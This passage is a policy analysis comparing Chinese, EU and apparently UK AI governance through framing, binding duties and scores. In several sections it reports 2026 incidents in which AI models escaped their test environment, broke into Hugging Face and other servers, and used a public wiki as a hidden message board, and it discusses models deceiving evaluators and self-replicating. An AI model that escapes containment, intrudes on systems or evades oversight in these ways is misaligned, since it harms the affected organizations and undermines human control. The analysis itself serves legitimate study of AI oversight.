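In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划). Its goals were for China to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) and to bring its AI to a "world-leading level" (世界领先水平) by 2030. This is a national dominance framing, though milder than the American "global AI dominance", since a country can be among the leaders without surpassing everyone. The State Council also promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI (安全、可靠、可控), and planned to have a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, along with the ability to assess and manage safety risks.

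The plan also describes an economy of "human–machine cooperation" (人机协同). The State Council was mostly thinking of work, although the phrase sounds like coexistence. One of its research priorities was systems that keep a person involved, because people and machines together solve some problems better than either alone. The phrase is the second of four slogans in a row, after "data-driven" (数据驱动) and before "integration across sectors" (跨界融合) and "joint creation and sharing" (共创分享). The State Council repeated the last three word for word in its "AI Plus" policy (人工智能+) of August 2025. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, quotes President Xi Jinping using them again in July 2026. China's AI rules changed a great deal over those nine years, so the unchanged phrase cannot explain the changes.

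AI Plus is mainly an industrial policy. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the first projects would concentrate on dangerous, dirty and exhausting work such as mining, work at height and disaster relief, according to 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). This kind of cooperation could save lives, but it doesn't give machines any standing in society.

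Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) in October 2023, mainly for an audience of foreign governments. Its principles, as China-US Focus lists them, include a "people-centered approach" (以人为本) and "AI for good" (智能向善). These stewardship phrases make people the beneficiaries of AI but do not specify who decides. Human primacy appears in a separate passage, which calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). A national committee under the science ministry had already used that phrase in the New Generation AI Ethics Norms (新一代人工智能伦理规范) of September 2021. The Initiative identifies who is responsible but provides no mechanism, deadline or inspector, so the passage scores 0 on the commitment scale.

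China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划) in Shanghai in July 2025. It proposes shared systems for testing and assessing risk, exchange of information about threats, and help for developing countries with computing power and training. Its principles include "respect for sovereignty" (尊重主权) and "safe and controllable" (安全可控). At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded in 2026. Neither the plan nor the organization places obligations on Chinese companies.

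"Controllable" (可控) is easy to misclassify in translation. It can mean that people control the machine, but in Chinese technology policy it often means that China controls the supply. The second sense appears in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a group of essays in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿) on what people need more of as AI grows stronger. Yang Jianlei calls there for an "independent and controllable" path (自主可控) because China still depends on foreign suppliers for advanced training chips. A researcher who counted every 可控 as a claim of human primacy would wrongly include worries about American export controls.

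The same group of essays combines different framings. In a single sentence, the editors ask readers to uphold "the position of humans as the subject" (人的主体地位), meaning that people act and machines serve, and to promote "harmonious human–machine coexistence" (人机和谐共生). Yang denies that AI is "digital life" and describes it as a tool of production. He then asks how China can move from "following" (跟随) to "leading" (引领) in the competition over AI. These framings are compatible if AI is a tool, since a country can live comfortably with a tool, keep charge of it and want the best one. They become harder to reconcile if AI starts to act on goals of its own.

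Xi raised that possibility in July 2026, when he asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think. Tang Shiqi, a dean at Peking University, took up the question in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), a set of replies in the Party journal 群众. He thinks humans cannot choose to submit to AI's rule, but he hopes AI will become an assistant, a partner (伙伴) and a constructive critic. He also leaves open whether machines might one day match human intuition and feeling. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, proposes "human-AI co-governance". Its details are conventional, since AI would identify risks and draft governance mechanisms while humans would make the final decisions. These are scholars' opinions, and they are better evidence of what official outlets will print than of what ministers intend.

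### Loss of control, from a technical framework to *Qiushi*

Officials were writing about loss of control well before 2026. In September 2025 a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (人工智能安全治理框架2.0). It added a principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) and describes loss of control as a possible threat to human survival and development. The first version, issued in 2024, had already warned that a future system might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. The framework recommends that humans keep final control over AI systems, but it is guidance and not legally binding.

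In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The website of *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's main theory journal, responded by publishing *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. 钟 compares the models to an exam candidate who breaks out of the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. He explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole planet into paper clips, and sensibly concludes that checking the safety of each sentence a model produces does not make its actions safe overall, because hundreds of small steps can add up to something nobody planned. But he attributes the gravest predictions to other people,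 citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control and Elon Musk's warning of a threat to human survival. He also notes that Yann LeCun thinks the fear exaggerated. He concludes that refusing to develop AI is "certainly not" (决不是) the answer.

The essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan), which *Qiushi* published on 16 November, went further. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations, and there could even be major risks that "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存). This time the warning is in the writer's own voice rather than attributed to a foreign scientist.

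Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), reports his view alongside a more cautious one, that the essay may express the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that it does not ask anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs also raises a doubt about the translation of 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst" that need not involve AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

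These readings are compatible, because Sheehan's point is about the wording and the outlet, and the cautious reading is about policy. The rest of the essay supports the cautious reading. The survival warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about slow and fragmented international rules, the gap between rich and poor countries, and unnamed states that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. If we follow Entman's advice to look for the most prominent problem and remedy, the essay is chiefly a stewardship text about fair global governance.

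The essay raises a new alarm but proposes familiar remedies. Its sentence on building laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response is nearly the same as one in the July commentary. Both writers probably took it from Xi's speech that month, which they both discuss. The writer wants AI kept under human control but also wants "reasonable room for experiment" (合理试验空间) for industry. Because rival powers mistrust each other, he would begin cooperation with "low-sensitivity" (低敏感) subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it leaves the most alarming risk in the essay until later.

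Still, the warning was deliberate. On 27 November the journal's website published a shorter version, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which drops the remedies but keeps the sentence on human survival. Official outlets can mention slowing down, though *Qiushi* does not. In February China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was better "to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety. *China Daily* publishes in English, mainly for foreigners, whereas *Qiushi* tells Party officials what to think about, so the lack of a call for a slowdown in *Qiushi* is more informative.

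### What a company must file and test

The binding rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The most important are the algorithm recommendation provisions (in force since March 2022), the Interim Measures on generative AI services (August 2023) and the labelling measures (September 2025). To offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public, a company would go through roughly the following steps.

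1. The company works out whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). If it does, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing. In practice the regulator treats chatbots for the general public as having these attributes.
2. It checks its training data and its model, or hires someone to do so. If it builds on another company's model, that model must itself have gone through filing.
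3. It applies to the regulator's provincial office. The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules given to workers who label data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. Provincial officials review the papers and try out the model, then pass the case to the national regulator, which publishes a list of the services it has accepted. The official term is "filing" (备案), but companies usually wait for acceptance before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.
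5. Within ten working days of launch the company files its algorithm separately, giving the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment.
6. Once the service is running, the company must label what it generates. It puts visible notices on content that could mislead people and hidden marks in the file data. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

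*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document issued by the national standards committee in February 2024, shows what the assessment in the second step involves. A national standard took over its role in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion of state power, harm to national unity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy, and two concern unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

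The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31. Human reviewers examine a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. It needs at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of these. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject altogether.

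Under the algorithm provisions, a company that refuses to correct certain violations faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), which a large company would hardly notice. Companies have more reason to fear losing access to the Chinese market, because the regulator can also suspend a service. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, the regulator can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm.

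### Do content rules amount to control over advanced AI?

China's rules partly prepare companies and officials for a more serious AI emergency. A company that must monitor its model, correct bad behaviour and withdraw the service on an official's order has built some of the systems it would need. Officials who have examined hundreds of models have also learned something about how the models work. The American federal government has no comparable general power to take a chatbot off the market.

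However, a refusal test shows only whether a model declines a forbidden question, not whether it would work around its instructions when given a long task and access to tools, as OpenAI's models did in July. A model that was good at deceiving its examiners would probably do well on all 31 risks. The July commentary's point about safe sentences and unsafe actions is in effect a criticism of China's own testing system, though the author aims it at American companies.

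The standards committee knew about the gap and, in the introduction to its 2024 document, advised companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI helping with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. The document sets tests, thresholds and numbers for the political content of training data and answers, but none for these risks.

The rules' second limitation is their scope. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An experiment like OpenAI's, run inside a company on an unreleased model, would fall outside the Measures, although ordinary laws against hacking would apply to the break-in. The provider of a modest chatbot with a large audience therefore has more to file than a laboratory that keeps a far more capable model to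 itself. Suspending a service also would not stop copies of a model that users had already downloaded, and 钟 wants governments to encourage open release.

The binding duty that comes closest to addressing loss of control is in the national measures on ethics review of science and technology, in force since December 2023. These require a second review by outside experts for a short list of sensitive research. The list includes highly autonomous decision systems, but only for uses that pose risks to safety or health. It also includes algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, which is the regulator's usual concern. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that the industry ministry was organizing AI ethics reviews in several cities by August 2026. Most Chinese AI standards are voluntary unless a regulator makes them a condition of something else, so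 the number of standards is a poor measure of how many duties companies have.

Voluntary and publicly funded work covers more of the risks. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments with an industry alliance and promised to test their models by simulating attacks. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as for deception and self-replication. Deception and self-replication are directly relevant to loss of control. However, developers do not have to submit their models for such tests or act on the results.

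### The promised AI law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法). 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The agency had made a similar promise in July, according to the headline of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The State Council had put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer reference to AI legislation. Wang said the work was for the five-year plan that ends in 2030 but gave no date for a bill, so his promise doesn't qualify as an official process at level 2 of the scale.

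In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article makes the government responsible for supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no specific requirements for frontier developers.

Wang's details suggest that the new law may not be especially strict. 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险*, reports that he promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which could cover development as well as public release and so close the gap left by Article 2. But he also promised transition periods, regular reviews to change rules that no longer fit, and "regulatory sandboxes" (监管沙盒), in which companies can test products under supervision with more tolerance for mistakes. The government would "push" (推动) developers to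 disclose risks and report incidents, which could become a legal duty or remain voluntary. He also wanted clearer boundaries between people and machines to prevent addiction and emotional dependence, an aim that fits poorly with describing AI as a partner.

AI safety incidents affected the agency's thinking. At the same press conference, Wang said that several such incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had helped deal with one of them, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). He concluded that no company or country could solve the problem alone and called for shared standards and warnings.

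### The framing or the political system?

China needs two sets of scores because its rules are much firmer for some risks than for others. These are the scores as of December 2026.

| Commitment | Harmful content from public services | Loss of control and other dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4: companies must stop and correct illegal output | 1: official guidance asks that humans keep final control |
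| Evaluation | 4: assessment and filing, with suspension as a penalty | 2: a state-backed laboratory tests for these abilities |
| Oversight | 4: the regulator can inspect and demand information | 4 for public services, 0 for models kept in-house |

The right-hand column is the one to compare with the American scores of 1, 2 and 1. Oversight has two numbers in that column because Article 19 does not limit inspectors to questions about content. They could ask how a public model came to deceive its users, but there is little sign that they routinely do. The article does not cover unreleased models.

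Anyone who knew China's political system could have predicted most of the left-hand column. The phrase that triggers a filing, "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", already appeared in the regulator's 2018 rules on security assessments for blogs, forums, chat groups and similar services. Officials later extended that system from people's posts to chatbots. The order of events is less conclusive. Both the algorithm provisions and the Interim Measures were in force before Xi announced his "people-centred" Initiative in October 2023, so the Initiative cannot have led to them. But the phrase about human control was already in the 2021 ethics norms, before either set of rules took effect.

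In its April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures, the regulator would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. By July it required only effective measures to improve them, and it had added the exemption for work that never reaches the public. Both versions required adherence to socialist values. Officials apparently relaxed rules that threatened Chinese companies' progress but not those that protected the Party's authority.

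Some duties fit the people-centred wording better than this account suggests. Under the algorithm provisions, companies must let users switch off personalized recommendations, must not use algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably different prices, and must protect the pay and rest of delivery riders whose orders an algorithm assigns. A government interested only in its own authority would have less reason to include these duties. They could also serve stability by preventing anger among riders and customers, but if every duty can be explained that way, the explanation is hard to test.

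Evidence from large samples of documents is limited. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du 2025), a dissertation that codes policy texts from 2017 to 2024, finds that binding legislation accounts for 37.9 percent of the regulatory approaches in the Chinese texts and that its use grew by 50 percent over the period. This supports the view that Chinese officials habitually turn to binding rules. But the figures measure how often an approach appears in documents, so they cannot show which risks the rules cover or whether anyone enforces them.

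For advanced AI, the comparison with the United States is more useful. American leaders talk about dominance and reject international control, while Chinese leaders talk about human control and shared governance. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that when Trump renamed AI, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change. Despite the difference in language, neither government requires its frontier developers to show that they can stop an advanced model, and both score 1 for control and 2 for evaluation. Both countries have leading AI companies that their governments want to succeed. Two cases are too few to prove that hosting these companies explains the lack of a requirement, but they give little support to the idea that talking about human control leads governments to require it.

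A Chinese AI law could change this. The human-control wording has appeared in official texts since at least 2021, so if the law included a duty to contain advanced models, the wording would have come first and could have predicted it. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 would explain the duty just as well.

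## The European Union: human-centric AI written into law

The European Union wrote its preferred description of AI into law. A group of experts recommended "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI in 2019, and legislators put both terms in the AI Act in 2024. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to fine frontier developers. This looks like the best evidence so far that wording predicts commitments. But the Union also hosts few frontier developers and has regulated products by detailed statute for decades, and either fact could explain the Act, whatever words the Union used to describe AI.

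### From guidelines to law to an industrial plan

In April 2019 the Commission's 52-member expert group on AI published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group described human-centric AI as a commitment to use the technology in the service of humanity and the common good. Trustworthy AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust. The first of the seven requirements was human agency and oversight, and the others included transparency, fairness and accountability. The framing is mostly one of stewardship, with human primacy in the first requirement.

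Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. The preamble repeats the seven requirements, and legislators turned several of them into duties, such as human oversight in Article 14. The Union chose binding rules while regulators elsewhere were mostly publishing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

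The wording came five years before the law, early enough to count as a prediction. However, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, three months after the guidelines, while seeking the Commission presidency, so the same political mood could have produced both the guidelines and the promise. The United States supported the OECD's similarly worded principles in May 2019, but Congress has passed no comparable law.

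The AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission published in April 2025, aims to make Europe a global leader in AI, mainly through money and infrastructure. It promises public support for computing centres, including up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as well as better access to data, training, and help for companies that want to adopt AI. It discusses the AI Act largely in terms of making compliance easier. The plan kept the EU's earlier language, judging by the law firm Reed Smith's summary of its aim as trustworthy, human-centric AI combined with innovation and investment.

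Competitiveness was already a theme in 2019, when the experts wrote of "responsible competitiveness", reasoning that people would prefer technology they could trust. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, later said that exporting Europe's rules would give Europe "a competitive advantage on the global stage", according to Engineers Ireland. The review *Who Can Change Course?* cites Mügge (2024), who found that European talk of AI sovereignty has generally been more about competitiveness and independence from foreign law than about citizens' control.

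The EU's emphasis changed more than its vocabulary. In 2019 it treated competitiveness as a benefit of making AI trustworthy. By 2025 competitiveness was the aim, and "trustworthy" described the kind of AI that Europe hoped to sell.

### What a human overseer must be able to do

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that affect access to jobs, credit or education, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Suppose a company sells employers a system that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which the company must supply the system in a form that enables the employer's overseer, as appropriate, to do five things:

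1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
3. Interpret the ranking correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The company can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the employer to carry out. When a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Legislators who consider this check disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, although a false match could be especially harmful in those areas.

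Article 14 translates human primacy into duties that are much more specific than any in American or Chinese law, but it covers high-risk systems, not frontier models as such. A hiring tool will need a way for people to stop it, but no article requires this for a model that can break into other organizations' computers.

### Do overseers catch errors?

The main criticism of Article 14 is that people asked to supervise automated systems often fail to notice when the systems are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each a standard category for suspected cancer. Every image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent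 of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the experts went wrong on more than half of the cases where oversight mattered. The researchers had the system make errors far more often than a good commercial product would. That probably made the task easier in one respect, since it is harder to stay alert for a fault that appears once a month.

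*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid didn't flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. These results partly support Article 14's demand for awareness of automation bias, but are discouraging for its two-person check. The check may do better than the experiment suggests, though, because the Act requires two separate confirmations and the crews worked together.

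Defenders of the Act reply that it was never meant to rely on human oversight alone. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that oversight is not a catch-all for managing risk. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after companies have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits it cannot override.

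The better reply is that a person and a machine together can outperform either alone, even if the person misses many of the machine's mistakes. In a Swedish trial that split about 80,000 women into two groups of nearly equal size, Lång and colleagues (2023) found 244 cancers with AI-supported screening and 203 with the usual two readers. AI support also reduced the reading work by 44 percent. This reply is convincing for cancer screening, where later tests reveal many of the mistakes, but weaker for hiring, because an employer seldom learns that a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

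Neither side can cite a legal standard that would settle the matter. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognized automation bias. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company might comply even if its overseer performs no better than the radiologists did.

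### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

The Act's rules for frontier models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this category if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a threshold set in Article 51, according to Taylor Wessing. The Commission can also add models by decision.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page sets out four duties for their developers. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

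These duties are short and general. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and tests each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. The Code also turns the duty to report incidents "without undue delay" into specific deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other serious harms.

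Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign is still bound by the duties and must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

The Code mostly lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Each sets its own criteria, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, and agrees not to proceed when a model exceeds them. This resembles the internal controls of the White House Accord, except that an outside body can demand the evidence and punish a company for an inadequate answer.

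### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand information, test a model or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the Union or have it withdrawn or recalled. Companies can be fined for breaking the main rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

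AI Office officials call technical dialogue with developers their "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and say that in one important way nothing would change in August. They still sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Others asked selected frontier developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

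The Office soon had more to ask about because of that summer's incidents. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay. On 11 September Regnier told developers to get their models under control and mentioned a possible recall. Cornelißen says the Commission had not previously raised recalls in connection with particular incidents.

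By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organizations, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. At a summit in Dublin on Europe's competitiveness, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

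By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under these rules. Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies would have a serious defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. If they are right, European law has much the same gap as China's Interim Measures. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and that wording would have little effect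 if the Act ignored everything before release. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was also public by then, so on a literal reading the exemption would not protect it. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risk properly, and the Union's courts will probably have to decide.

Critics also doubt whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it. In an open letter to European leaders, summarized by Uuk, they object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and call for the capacity to verify those declarations. The Union already has some of this capacity. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

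The comparison with the United States is awkward, because the American government has made Anthropic suspend access to a model, while the Commission has an explicit legal power to do the same and has not used it. The Union's advantage is that a company can read in advance what it must do and on what grounds the Commission may act.

### The Digital Omnibus

The frontier rules came into force on time, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. It moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives both dates. The first group of duties, including Article 14, would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

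The delay is a useful test of whether wording predicts action, because the EU postponed duties under the Act without changing its framing. The Act still promotes human-centric and trustworthy AI, and Article 14 reads as it did before, so something else must explain the delay. The European Commission said that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems with implementation, including the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed to show compliance. The turn to competitiveness also made a delay easier to defend.

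The framing may still have restrained legislators, since they postponed the duties rather than repealing them. The Commission is also continuing to prepare for the duties by consulting on a form that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2027 to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights.

The same amendment also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A scandal at X explains this ban better than the word "human-centric" does. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X after such images, made with its Grok tool, appeared on the platform.

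The delay benefited employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, which would have borne the postponed duties. The frontier duties, which kept their date, fall mostly on American companies. During the negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models. France and Germany each had a promising developer at the time, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Both the delay and the earlier opposition fit the hosting explanation. But the frontier rules had a finished Code of Practice by 2025, while the high-risk rules lacked their standards, which would explain the different dates without favouritism.

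### Human-centred language inside German economic policy

Germany shows how the same human-centred language can support both regulation and restraint. Its 2018 strategy, under the slogan "AI Made in Germany", had a budget of €3 billion and focused on human-centred applications, according to the OECD. Hälterlein, in *Imagining and Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reads the strategy as a product of ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought in which the state sets firm rules for competition but otherwise leaves the market alone.

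In his account, human-centric AI is both an ethical ideal and a German way of competing. The strategy reflected a fear of dependence on foreign technology, and presented the global race as one between ways of governing AI, with a European "third way" between American markets and Chinese state control. A government on this path has to avoid governing too much or too little. Risk-based regulation is the natural compromise, because it concentrates rules on the most dangerous uses and leaves the rest alone.

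If Hälterlein is right, the Omnibus was consistent with human-centred language, because legislators had decided that they were in danger of governing too much. This makes the Union's behaviour easier to understand but harder to predict, since the same vocabulary can justify both a strict law and its postponement. The study covers only one national strategy, and member states' strategies diverge on human-centric values, so the interpretation may fit Germany better than the Union.

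### Scores, and what explains them

These are the scores for December 2026. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a separate treaty, does not affect them.

| Commitment | High-risk systems | Frontier models on the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3: overseers must be able to override and stop systems from December 2027 | 4: developers must mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can order a recall |
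| Evaluation | 3: companies must assess systems before sale, from the same date | 4: developers must test models for systemic risks |
| Oversight | 3: national authorities will be able to inspect and fine | 4: the AI Office can demand information and access, and the Commission can fine |

Without the Omnibus, most high-risk systems would have scored 4 throughout the left-hand column. The postponement appears only as scores that stayed at 3 instead of rising to 4, because the scale gives the same 3 to a duty that starts next week and one that starts in 2028. The regulated products, whose duties were due later, would still have scored 3.

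The 4 for control of frontier models is the most debatable score. No article requires a developer to prove that it can stop its model, but the Act's preamble counts problems of human control among systemic risks, so the binding duty to mitigate those risks covers them. A coder who wanted an explicit duty would give 1, for the Code's voluntary provisions on loss of control. All three frontier scores would fall to 0 for unreleased models if courts accepted a broad research exemption.

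Even so, the Union's frontier scores are well above America's and, for control and evaluation, above China's. But its wording is closer to China's than to America's. The Union and China differ less in what they say about people than in how many frontier developers they host and whether they tend to regulate product safety or public speech.

Since February 2026, incidents seem to have changed the wording faster than the wording has changed the law. At a summit in India that month, Virkkunen said that AI governance must move beyond safety debates to access and practical results, according to TelecomLive's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*, although she also told NDTV that the safety of society could not be ignored. By October she was insisting on human direction and control. Between the two statements, AI agents had escaped from their test environments and the Commission's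 long-scheduled powers had taken effect, but Article 55 had been part of the law since 2024.

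## The United Kingdom: three changes of wording and one testing institute

British ministers have described advanced AI in three ways since 2023. Rishi Sunak treated it as a safety problem, Keir Starmer's government mainly as a source of growth that needed security, and Andy Burnham as something humans must always control. One institute has tested frontier models throughout, without ever having the legal power to demand them. Britain is therefore a useful test of whether wording matters, especially after July 2026, when Burnham replaced Starmer. Both men belong to the Labour Party, and Kanishka Narayan has been a minister dealing with AI under each.

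### Safety, 2023 and 2024

The AI Security Institute began with a meeting at Downing Street in 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. That November, Sunak announced the institute, then named the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park, where governments also signed a declaration on AI risks. The leading companies were willing to let it test their models, so it could start work without waiting for a law.

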